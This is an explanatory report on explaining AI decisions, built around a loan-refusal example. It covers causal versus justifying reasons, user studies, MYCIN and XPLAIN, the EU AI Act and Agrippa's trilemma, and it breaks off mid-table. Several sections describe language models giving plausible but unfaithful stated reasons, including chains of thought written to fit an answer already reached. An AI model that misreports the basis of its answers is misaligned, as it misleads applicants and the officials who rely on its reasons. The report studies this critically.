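# Asking an AI system for its reasons: follow-up questions, the limits of its explanations, and the answer "I don't know"

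## What kinds of reason can an AI system give?

People who receive a judgement from an AI system often want to know the reason for it, and a chatbot will readily give one. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds explanations of AI systems' outputs for people and tests them. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traced the field back to a burst of work on the expert systems of the late twentieth century. It revived in the 2010s, when developers hoped that people would trust systems they could understand. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, but people who ask "why?" can want quite different things.

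### One word, three questions

A woman applies for a bank loan to buy a used car. An AI system that advises the bank's loan officers recommends refusal, and she asks why. The bank might reply that her application scored below the pass mark, mostly because of her existing debts and the age of the car. This is a causal explanation, an account of what in the system and its input produced the answer. The bank might instead reply that the repayments would take half her income, and that borrowers in that position often default. This is a justification, an account of why the answer is right, whatever produced it. Or the bank might reply that it uses the system to keep defaults below two per cent of its lending, which explains the purpose of the advice.

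All of these replies can be true together, but any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right. If a clerk entered her debts twice, the doubled figure caused the refusal, but her real debts might still have been enough to justify refusing her.

Philosophers make similar distinctions about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action from reasons for which someone acts, and gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. Lower child obesity favours the tax, but a corrupt minister may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Other reasons explain an action but neither favour it nor motivate anyone to do it. An older version of the entry gives the example of Othello, whose false belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains why he killed her, though nothing justifies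 the killing. Somewhat similarly, a mistyped figure can explain a loan system's decision without justifying it, although the system has no motive as Othello did.

Miller borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because designers wanted them to roll. A loan system is more like a ball bearing, since its purpose comes from the people who built it and the bank that uses it. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) contrasts "in order to" explanations with mechanistic ones, such as that a car stopped because it ran out of gas. It avoids calling the mechanistic kind "causal" because in everyday speech a cause can be any reason. This report uses "causal explanation" in the narrow sense.

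A conversation can shift from one sense of "why" to another without anyone noticing. Miller imagines a user questioning a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. The user asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. The user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training examples were labelled "spider". The user then points out that an octopus also has eight legs and asks why the program didn't choose that label. It answers that its function is only to classify arthropods. The last reply gives a purpose. The second reply gives the cause of the program's rule, and it supports the rule only if the people who labelled the examples got them right.

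US lending law happens to pick out one of these senses rather precisely. Lenders who refuse credit must give reasons, and the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It must disclose "age of automobile" if that was an actual reason, even where the link between an old car and a bad debt is unclear. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. So the law demands causes and leaves justification aside. (The bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, but the main changes that Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants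 and special lending programmes.)

Even a causal explanation involves a choice. The commentary accepts two ways of picking the main factors from a credit score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. With invented scores for the car loan, where higher is better, the two can disagree:

| Factor | This applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
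|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 15 | 27 | 12 | 25 | 10 |
| Age of car | 8 | 14 | 6 | 22 | 14 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 4 |

Existing debt ranks first under one method, and the age of the car ranks first under the other. Nobody has hidden anything and both calculations are correct, but the "main reason" depends on whom the lender compares her with.

### How three sorts of system come by an explanation

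A rule-based program applies rules written by its programmers, such as "refuse the loan if repayments exceed 40 per cent of income and the applicant has held her job for less than a year". It records which conditions applied and prints that record when someone asks why. *Explanation as a primary task in problem solving* recounts that the medical program MYCIN was among the first to answer "why" and "how" queries. The printed record shows the rules the program actually used, but it may not explain why the programmers chose 40 per cent.

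A trained classifier usually has no such rules to print. Its developers start from records of past loans, some repaid and some not, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those records. A person can read the result directly if it is a small decision tree or a short weighted sum. For anything larger, developers use a separate method. LIME, one of the best known, makes many altered copies of the application (less debt, a newer car), collects the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. The simple model gives a list of influential inputs, perhaps with existing debt first and the age of the car below it. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) explains that such a model is a local approximation. It describes how the classifier treats applications close to this one and may be quite wrong about others. Another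 method looks for a change that would have reversed the result. It might find that the classifier would have advised lending if she had owed 3,000 dollars less.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text piece by piece, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next given everything before it. Given the loan application, a language model writes "refuse". When asked why, it runs the same process again on a text that now includes the application, its own "refuse" and the question. Sarkar (2024) emphasizes this point in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. LIME's list comes from measurements of the classifier, whereas the language model's explanation is another output, with no more authority than the answer it explains. Sarkar concludes that the explanation cannot reflect the process behind the answer if the model has no access to information about that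 process when it writes.

The same model reads the same application when it makes the decision and when it explains it, so its explanation may well name the right factors, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this. Experiments are needed to find out whether models have some usable access to their own workings, since the way they generate text does not settle the question.

Users can't tell from the form of an explanation how it was produced, either. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, point out that a language model can also produce a list of the words that mattered most, or a statement of what would have changed its answer. These look just like the output of the separate methods for classifiers, but the model generates them the same way it generates any other text. The model may also answer a different "why" from the one the user meant. When Liao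 and Vaughan asked ChatGPT why-questions in 2023, it often replied with a justification that had little to do with its internal process, such as the function its recommendation served.

### Faithful and plausible

A system's stated reason is what it says, in words, when someone asks why it gave an answer. Many papers call this a self-explanation. A stated reason is faithful if it names the factors that really influenced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused these two properties, and insisted that an explanation can have either without the other.

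In the loan example, suppose the system relied almost entirely on the applicant's postcode, but its stated reason is that her income cannot support the repayments. She will probably believe this because lenders refuse people on that ground every day, so the reason is plausible but unfaithful. If the system instead based its decision on the age of the car and reported that, the reason would be faithful, though she may well think it absurd.

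A faithful explanation can still be false. Suppose the system misreads an applicant's income of 48,000 dollars as 4,800 and refuses her for low income. "Income too low" is then a faithful account of a bad decision, but it is false about her. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) uses the word "truthful" for explanations that agree with the facts about the world. An explanation can also be truthful but unfaithful, which is harder to spot. Suppose her income really is low, but the system never used it. The stated reason would still pass every check against her file.

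Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst kind in legal settings. They imagined a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation beside it for the program's actual reasoning. The judge would have been more wary of a clumsy explanation.

They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a strict critic can always find a case where it doesn't match how the system actually works. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. A notice that names two factors out of twenty may serve the applicant well if those two largely determined the decision, but an engineer looking for a fault in the system would need more.

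### Reasoning before the answer, reasons after it

Language models can also write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with an arithmetic problem in which John has five apples and gives two to Jane. The model writes that he starts with five, that five minus two is three, and then that he has three left. In the loan case, the model might add up the applicant's debts, divide the repayments by her income, compare the result with the bank's limit, and then write "refuse".

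The order matters because each new piece of text depends on the text already there. The model writes the sums before "refuse", so they can help to produce that answer. An explanation that the user requests afterwards cannot have helped. The same is true of reasons that follow the verdict in a response to a single request, such as "Should the bank lend? Explain." However, Sarkar notes that a request for an explanation can change the answer if it is in the prompt from the start.

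Reasoning that comes before the answer can influence it, but it may not. The postcode might have tilted the model towards refusal before it wrote anything, and the model might then have written the sums to fit. Agarwal and colleagues describe ways to test for this, such as cutting the reasoning short or planting a mistake in it. If the answer never changes, the written steps probably had little influence on it. So a chain of thought looks more like a record than a later explanation does, but it too can be plausible and unfaithful.

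### Three tests of an explanation

People may call an explanation good because users like it, because it describes the system accurately, or because it helps users make good decisions. An explanation can meet any one of these standards without meeting another.

It is easiest to find out whether users like an explanation, because one can ask them. But their approval is no evidence that the explanation is true of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already have to understand the model, and so would not need the explanation.

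An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, so they make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show how the system reached its answer.

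An explanation can also be accurate but useless. A complete printout of a classifier's numbers would be true of the system, but it wouldn't help a loan officer with ten minutes for each file. She needs an explanation that helps her accept the system's advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far an explanation's usefulness depends on its faithfulness. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) want researchers to test whether explanations help people make informed decisions and act on them, but they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Sarkar considers faithfulness less essential, because someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, and can check that without learning anything about the model that wrote it.

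Both seem right, but about different users. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves suggest that people treat a model's reasons as arguments to weigh, and a loan officer can do that. If the stated reason is that the applicant's debts are too high, the officer can check the debts in the file and judge the argument without knowing what went on inside the system. The applicant needs to know what the decision was actually based on. If she is told that her income was too low when the system was going by her postcode, she could take a second job and apply again, and it would still refuse her.

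## Why do people ask an AI system for reasons?

The woman who wanted a car loan asked for a reason because the bank refused her. If it had approved the loan, she probably wouldn't have asked. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and found that people mostly ask about events that seem abnormal or unexpected to them. They usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes rather than a full list. They also treat an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer takes into account what they already know.

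Most of that research concerns people explaining things to each other. A few later studies examine whether the same habits appear when a machine gives the explanation.

### Surprise

The psychologist Fritz Heider, whose work Miller draws on, thought that people look for explanations to build a stable picture of a person or thing, so that they can predict and control it. An unexpected event suggests that the picture is wrong somewhere.

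Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tested whether people are more likely to want an explanation from a robot when its actions surprise them more. They described kitchen tasks to 33 students, researchers and faculty members. In their leading example, a user tells a household robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher, but the robot ignores the cups, drives to the dishwasher and opens it. For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from one to five and said whether they would want the robot to explain itself. Across 120 answers, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

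In terms of probability rather than odds, a one-point increase in surprise would raise an even chance of wanting an explanation to about 77 per cent. If the surprise ratings entered the statistical model as the numbers one to five, its coefficients also imply that about 40 per cent of people who were not surprised at all would still want an explanation, as would nearly 90 per cent of those at the middle of the scale.

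The link looks real, but its size is uncertain. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, who read about a robot rather than living with one. Every scenario involved an odd action, so the survey cannot show how often people want explanations of routine behaviour.

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 people without technical training about imagined AI systems that priced houses, predicted diabetes, drove cars or identified birds. When the system's prediction conflicted with their own, most would question it, and a majority wanted an explanation. Many asked for a list of the main factors so that they could see where the system's reasoning differed from theirs. Some wanted to check whether it had all the information they had.

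But surprise did not always lead to a question. Some participants who were sure of their own judgement would lose trust in the system and not look at its explanation. Others would go to a human expert or get a second opinion.

People were less interested in explanations when the system agreed with them, and one said she would "not even waste my time" on one. A few still wanted explanations for practical reasons. A participant in the house-price task wanted the reasons for the estimate ready in case a buyer complained of overcharging. Another, told she had a high risk of diabetes, wanted to know which parts of her health record mattered most so that she could change her habits.

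### Why this and not that?

People who ask for a reason rarely say what they had expected instead. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, imagine a robot that helps its owner bake a birthday cake and then puts the cake on the patio table until the party. The owner asks why it is outside. "It has to stay cool" is true, but the owner already knows that. The owner wants to know why the cake isn't in the fridge, so the useful answer is that it doesn't fit there.

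That answer is a contrastive explanation, which explains why one outcome occurred rather than another that the asker had in mind. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the actual outcome the "fact" and the expected one the "foil". A contrastive explanation can be short because it only has to name a difference between the fact and the foil, so the robot can leave out the icing and the birthday.

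Finding the foil is harder. When the loan applicant asks why the bank refused her, she might mean any of these:

- Why did you refuse me instead of lending?
- Why did you refuse me when you lent to my brother, who earns the same?
- Why did you refuse me this year when you lent to me last year?

The answer to the first question might be her debts, the answer to the second her brother's newer car, and the answer to the third her recent change of job. The two ways of ranking credit factors under US lending law can give different results for much the same reason.

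A system can ask the user what she expected, or it can guess. Spillner and colleagues propose that a household robot should keep a record of its dealings with each user and mention whatever that user is least likely to know. Even if the robot knows that the owner expected the cake to go in the fridge, it still has to guess why. The owner may not realise that the cake is too big, or may not have noticed how cold it is outside. Or the owner may know both and think that a patio is no place for a cake, in which case correcting the robot matters more than explaining its choice.

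Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question contains a hidden contrast. Miller tends to think they all do, but he reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, because they think people ask some questions out of plain curiosity. Someone who wonders how banks come to refuse loans has no contrast in mind and needs a longer explanation of how one thing leads to another.

Miller also found that people prefer causes to statistics. "Twelve per cent of applicants like you default" might accurately summarise the bank's records, but the applicant will want to know why people like her default.

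The robot survey gives some support to the idea that people want a few selected causes. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rate the usefulness of several kinds of explanation out of five. Explanations that gave only the key circumstances behind the action scored 4.4 on average. In the dishwasher case, such an explanation might be that the robot cannot open the door with its hands full. Explanations that listed many of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9, and those that gave only its overall goal scored 1.6, probably because the user had set the goal.

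### What people want the reasons for

Two people who ask the same question may want to do different things with the answer. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. One worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. Its users needed to know why a delivery would be late because the reason determined what they did next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem.

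Liao and colleagues built the interviews around a "question bank", a list of questions users might ask about an AI system. They based its nine categories on what existing explanation methods could answer, including questions about the system's training data, its accuracy, the reasons for a particular output and the changes that would reverse that output. The practitioners then recalled what their own users asked. Of the 170 questions that came up, 124 fitted the categories. Some of the others were about how the system would change over time, what a term meant or how other people had fared with the system. Questions about why the system had given a particular answer, which users typically asked after a surprising result, ranked near the top, while questions about accuracy ranked near the bottom. The practitioners also said that users' questions became narrower as they got to know a system,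 much as in a conversation.

This evidence is second-hand, since designers were reporting what users wanted. In *Information that matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025) studied people whom such systems might affect, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. They asked the 24 participants, all in Austria and with little or no experience of AI, to vote on whether to adopt one of two systems. One was an algorithm that scored job-seekers' chances of finding work, and the other was a wristband that detected falls among older people. Before voting, participants could question a researcher for 15 minutes, and then for another 15 with a shortened version of the question bank in front of them.

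Many of their questions were missing from the bank. They asked 18 times what the system was meant to achieve and 28 times how it would fit into the organisation using it. A counsellor wanted to know whether she could still have a proper conversation with a job-seeker, since some people open up only at the third or fourth meeting. They asked most of their questions about training data, and many about the system's technical details, only after the researchers had given them the list. A survey that offers people technical questions may therefore exaggerate how much they care about the answers.

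The questions from these studies can be sorted roughly by motive, though one question can serve several:

| Motive | A typical question | What would answer it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn | How can I tell this bird from a similar one? | Facts about the birds | Jin and colleagues |
| To check the answer | Why this result and not the one I expected? | The factors that made the difference | Liao and colleagues |
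| To predict or control the system | What would have to change for a different result? | How the output varies with the input | Liao and colleagues |
| To contest a decision | Is there a right of appeal? | A procedure, and someone to appeal to | Schmude and colleagues |
| To hold someone responsible | Who is responsible for using this system? | The people or organisation in charge | Schmude and colleagues |

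Explainable AI mostly serves people who want to check, predict or control a system. Even a thorough inspection of how the system works would not reveal who decided to use it or where to appeal. The question bank had little on either, perhaps because it started from what algorithms could explain.

Schmude and colleagues found that people who saw high risks in a system asked more about the intentions behind it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The finding is plausible, but it rests largely on a comparison between an employment algorithm and a wristband, which differ in many other ways. Participants asked only four questions about responsibility.

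In *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether people with different aims ask different questions. They showed 89 people an AI system's predictions about heart disease risk and asked them to imagine being the patient. The participants' goal was to understand the system's reasoning for one patient, to change the prediction for another, and to keep it for a third. The participants then chose at least three follow-up questions from a list of six.

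Their choices shifted with the goal. "What would keep my result the same?" came first when people wanted to keep a low-risk prediction and last when they wanted to understand or change a prediction. The average overlap between a person's lists for two goals was between 0.34 and 0.40, on a scale where 0 means the lists had nothing in common and 1 means they had the same questions in the same order. But the question of how to get a different result came first for both understanding and changing the prediction, and second even for keeping it. Each goal was paired with a different patient, so the patients' details may account for some of the differences.

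### The answers people prefer

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) showed 20 practising auditors output from a simulated expert system for auditing. They compared three kinds of explanation: a trace of the system's steps, a justification of its conclusion and a statement of its strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

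Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions take judgement, matter a great deal and are hard to verify. Lending is arguably one of them, and loan officers, like auditors, are professionals who weigh advice about other people's affairs. The result is a reason to doubt that professionals mainly want to see a program's steps. But 20 auditors are too few to estimate reliably how much better a justification works, and their responses are weak evidence about loan applicants. Expert systems of that era also generally used rules from human specialists, whereas a language model composes its own justifications.

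The experiment also measured acceptance, which is desirable only if the advice is good. People can be satisfied with explanations that tell them almost nothing. Miller points out that the explainer and the person asking may have different goals. A developer who wants users to trust a system might choose a convincing explanation over a more accurate one.

In another experiment, Maruf and colleagues compared contrastive explanations with plain ones. Participants imagined running a childcare centre or working in sales for a telephone company, with an AI system that predicted which children would get a place or which customers would leave. They guessed each outcome, saw the system's prediction and then read two explanations side by side. The plain one listed the facts that had led to the prediction. The contrastive one began with what someone might have expected from the data. One, for example,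 began by noting that children with good current childcare usually go on the waiting list, then explained that the system had learned that they almost always get priority if their parents' work is demanding and their health is average.

In the childcare version, 41 people made 205 comparisons. They preferred the contrastive explanation in 112 and the plain one in 45, and liked both or neither in the rest. In the telephone version, 42 people made 252 comparisons and preferred the contrastive explanation in 117 and the plain one in 78. This preference appeared only when the prediction differed from the participant's own guess, as Miller's account would suggest. In the childcare version, it appeared whether or not the prediction matched the guess, although people who had guessed right found more irrelevant or misleading material in the contrastive explanations than in the plain ones.

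The contrastive explanations were also about twice as long, averaging 60 words against 29, and people often prefer longer explanations. Maruf and colleagues reply that length cannot fully explain the preference because some of the long explanations did no better than the short ones. In the telephone version, for instance, when the outcome was unsurprising, people did not favour contrastive explanations of why a particular fact had made no difference. The reply is fair, but comparing contrastive explanations with plain ones of equal length would have been a better test. The participants were also mostly young adults in Australia, and they had nothing at stake in the cases they judged.

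These results are compatible with Ye and Johnson's, because an applicant who is refused a loan may well want both a contrastive explanation ("Your debts would have to be 3,000 dollars lower") and a justification ("Borrowers with debts like yours often fail to repay").

### Reasons owed by law

Someone who wants to contest a decision may also have a legal right to reasons. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, according to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing loan applications,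 as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) notes, so an applicant could learn how far the loan officer relied on the system. The list of factors required by US law need not reveal this. The right's starting date is less clear. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, but an amending law has delayed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the delay, as first proposed, as applying to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On that wording, the right has existed since August 2026, but a bank could argue that it has no force until the rules for the systems it covers begin to apply.

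## Where do a system's reasons run out?

Anyone given a reason can ask for the reason behind it, and then ask again. We can look up exactly where the reasons stopped in the medical programs of the 1970s and 1980s, because their builders had to store every reason the programs could give.

### What MYCIN could answer

A team at Stanford built MYCIN to advise doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Specialists supplied its rules, each with a number for how strongly it supported its conclusion. During a consultation, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering one of the program's questions.

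*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces part of a session with MYCIN. The program prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established the organism's shape, its response to a laboratory stain and its need for oxygen. Given these findings, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. The doctor types WHY again, and the program replies that it needs the family to identify the organism.

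The HOW command worked in the other direction. When the doctor asked how the program had established the organism's need for oxygen, it cited another rule. When the doctor asked how it had established the result of the stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how a MYCIN user could repeat the WHY command until she reached the program's topmost goal. If she repeated HOW, she would eventually reach something she had typed in herself. Neither stopping point need trouble a doctor, who knows why she wants to treat an infection and can check the stain she reported. However, MYCIN required users to spell out every question in full, whatever had come before, a weakness that Johanna Moore's dialogue systems later addressed.

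### The rule about tetracycline

William Clancey, a member of the team, found a more serious gap when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that WHY in MYCIN could only mean "Why do you want this information?" A student could not find out why a rule was correct, because the team had never stored the answer.

His example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Behind it lies a chain of reasons:

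| Step | Did MYCIN store it? |
|---|---|
| The patient is a young child and the drug is tetracycline | Yes, as the rule's conditions |
| The drug settles in growing bones by a process called chelation | No |
| The child's teeth discolour permanently | No |
| This is an undesirable change to the body | No |
| So the doctor should not prescribe the drug | Yes, as the rule's conclusion |

The program could therefore explain what caused its advice by citing the rule, but it had no justification for the rule itself. It could give good advice without one, since the steps in between are the same for every child. When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors very often could not either, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reciting steps they normally went through.

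Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no justification that could have been stored. The program tried its rules in the order the team had entered them, so the correct answer to "Why did you consider this possibility first?" was often just the rule's number. That explanation is perfectly faithful, but it gives a student no reason to copy the program.

The team could have added the missing steps about bones and teeth, but each new step raises another question, such as how chelation happens or which molecules take part. Clancey observed that these questions soon lead to the theory of chemical bonds, and that no level of detail is the natural place to stop. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, say that builders have to stop somewhere, either because nobody knows the mechanism or because the details are no use to anyone.

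Their own prototype let users choose how detailed an explanation should be. When a user with little expertise asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program answered that the gland raises the calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If she asked for more detail, it added that the calcium comes from the breakdown of bone and passes into the urine. The builders could attach a short note about the mechanism to any step they had decided not to divide further.

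People usually stop asking for reasons long before they reach chemistry. Clancey thought that they rest on "islands of familiarity", and remarked that nobody feels compelled to ask why people don't want black teeth. Familiarity explains well when a listener feels satisfied, but a familiar reason may be false. Medical students long used the idea that bacteria eat glucose to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited that explanation, though it still helps students remember the rule.

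### How XPLAIN recorded the missing reasons

William Swartout met the same problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at a dose not much larger than the useful one. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), he shows what happened when the program requested the calcium level in a patient's blood and the user typed "why?". It replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check for sensitivities, and that it was now checking for sensitivity due to calcium. It could not explain why calcium mattered. The programmers had needed to know this to write the program, but the program could run without that knowledge, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

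Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the advisory program and recorded each step. It drew on facts about causes and on general methods. One fact was that raised calcium and too much digitalis can both push the heart into the same dangerous rhythm. One method was to look for any finding that causes the same danger as an overdose, and to reduce the dose in patients who have it. XPLAIN applied this method to its facts, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote an instruction for each. It worked in this way from the broad goal of administering digitalis down to simple operations.

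When a user asked why the new program asked for the potassium level, it could look up the method and facts that had produced the instruction. It replied that it was anticipating digitalis poisoning, explained how low potassium and excess digitalis both endanger the heart, and concluded that it would lower the dose if potassium was low. This reply justified the instruction and, unlike a justification added after the program was finished, also gave a true account of how the instruction came to be there.

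The need to supply reasons also exposed a mistake. The old program had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, like raised calcium. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports that the disease did not satisfy the conditions of the general method. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation.

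XPLAIN's reasons also ran out, but at a deeper level. It could not explain its built-in operations, such as addition, though Swartout thought this was rarely a problem because they were so simple. Its stored facts were a more important limit. If a doctor asked why raised calcium disturbs the heart, the program could give only the causes someone had entered.

### Must every chain of reasons end?

A better-stocked program would last for more rounds of "why?", but an old argument suggests that no store of reasons could be enough. Philosophers call it Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient Greek sceptic. It concerns what justifies a belief, which is a different matter from what satisfies a listener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* sets it out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

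1. A justified belief either owes its justification to other beliefs or has it without their help.
2. No belief has it without their help.
3. So every justified belief depends on a chain of other beliefs.
4. Every such chain goes on forever, circles back on itself or contains an unjustified belief.
5. An endless chain cannot justify a belief.
6. A circular chain cannot justify a belief.
7. A chain that contains an unjustified belief cannot justify a belief.
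8. So no belief is justified.

Suppose a loan officer believes that an applicant's debts make him a bad risk. Her reason is that most borrowers with such debts have defaulted, and she believes that because of the bank's records. If someone asks why she trusts the records, she can cite the auditors, but then she has to say why she trusts them. Sooner or later she will repeat herself or have nothing more to say.

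Few philosophers accept the conclusion, so most look for a false premise. Foundationalists reject the premise that a belief can be justified only with help from other beliefs. Many think that experience can provide the justification instead. On this view, a man who sees a tomato in front of him is justified in believing that it is there without inferring it from anything. Critics ask why an experience should justify a belief. Some foundationalists answer that certain experiences are reliably connected with the truth, and others hold that the power of experience to justify beliefs is a basic fact with no further explanation.

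Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another rather than forming a chain in which each depends on the next. They think justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs that fit together well. The main objection is that a system can be coherent but disconnected from the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reader and a swimmer who exchange all their beliefs. Each set is as coherent as before, but the reader now believes that she is swimming.

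Infinitists accept the endless chain of reasons. To the objection that nobody has infinitely many beliefs, they reply that the further reasons only have to be available when someone asks. They have more trouble explaining how a long row of unjustified beliefs could justify anything if one such belief cannot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* notes that infinitists admit that every chain of reasons people actually cite comes to an end. They deny only that the last reason is beyond challenge.

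Ludwig Wittgenstein took another view in *On Certainty*, where he wrote that "justification comes to an end". Moyal-Sharrock, a scholar of his work, reads him as saying that our most basic certainties are not open to proof or doubt, because they are the background against which we prove and doubt things. On this reading, he rejects the premise that a chain of reasons must fail if it ends in something unjustified. A critic might reply that people have been certain of many things that turned out to be false, and that a background certainty can be hard to tell from a prejudice.

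All sides can therefore agree that a stated chain of reasons stops somewhere, even if they disagree about whether it stops in a good place. MYCIN's "You said so" is a fairly good stopping place in the foundationalist's sense, because it refers the question to a person who has seen the stain. The tetracycline rule stopped because nobody had typed in the rest of the reasons, so a program's inability to give further reasons is not evidence that none exist.

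### People who run out of reasons

Iwasa (2013) argues in *Moral Applicability of Agrippa's Trilemma* that the trilemma applies at least to attempts to justify moral beliefs by reason. In a well-known experiment, people seemed to run out of moral reasons after only a few questions.

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, told participants about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex and come to no harm. Most participants said that this was wrong, and many gave harm as their reason, such as psychological damage. The experimenter reminded them that the story ruled this out. Most still insisted that the act was wrong, and many said they could not find the words to explain why. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. They counted 38 such statements from 23 participants for the incest story, and two for a more ordinary comparison dilemma about a man called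 Heinz.

On one interpretation, the participants felt that the act was wrong before they looked for arguments, so their judgement never depended on the arguments and they kept it when the arguments failed. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) made a broader challenge to the view that moral reasoning causes moral judgement. The idea is plausible, since people are often wrong about their own motives in other settings.

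However, the evidence for dumbfounding is thin. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) points out that direct support for it came from that single study. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* reports three further studies that undermine the usual interpretation. Participants tended not to believe the story's claim that the siblings' act was harmless. Experimenters could get people to look dumbfounded even though they had reasons that the counterarguments did not address, and those people later took back what they had said. The estimated rate of dumbfounding fell to about zero under a stricter test that allowed for participants' own beliefs about harm and their own standards.

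The criticism is strong, because a participant who doubts that the siblings escaped harm still has a reason, even though the experimenter has ruled it out.

### A system that can always write another reason

A person with no reasons left to give usually falls silent, repeats herself or says so. MYCIN had a fixed last answer, but a language model doesn't, because it can answer each further "why?" by generating more text. Developers can train a model to stop giving reasons, but the way it generates text doesn't force it to.

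This is partly an advantage. A model that has learned from medical texts can explain chelation to a student, which MYCIN could not. But it can also keep writing where the medical knowledge ends, and what it writes there may look just like what came before. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, warn that language models can produce compelling but spurious explanations, and that people may then demand fewer genuine ones.

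In this invented example, a model judges that a bank should not refuse a careful borrower a loan because of her postcode, and a user asks "why?" four times.

| Round | The model's reply | Support or restatement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her neighbours' defaults would count against her, although she has always repaid | Adds support: a fact about the case |
| 2 | Lenders should judge people by their own conduct | Adds support: a principle that one can test on other cases |
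| 3 | It is unfair to judge people by what others have done | Restates the principle |
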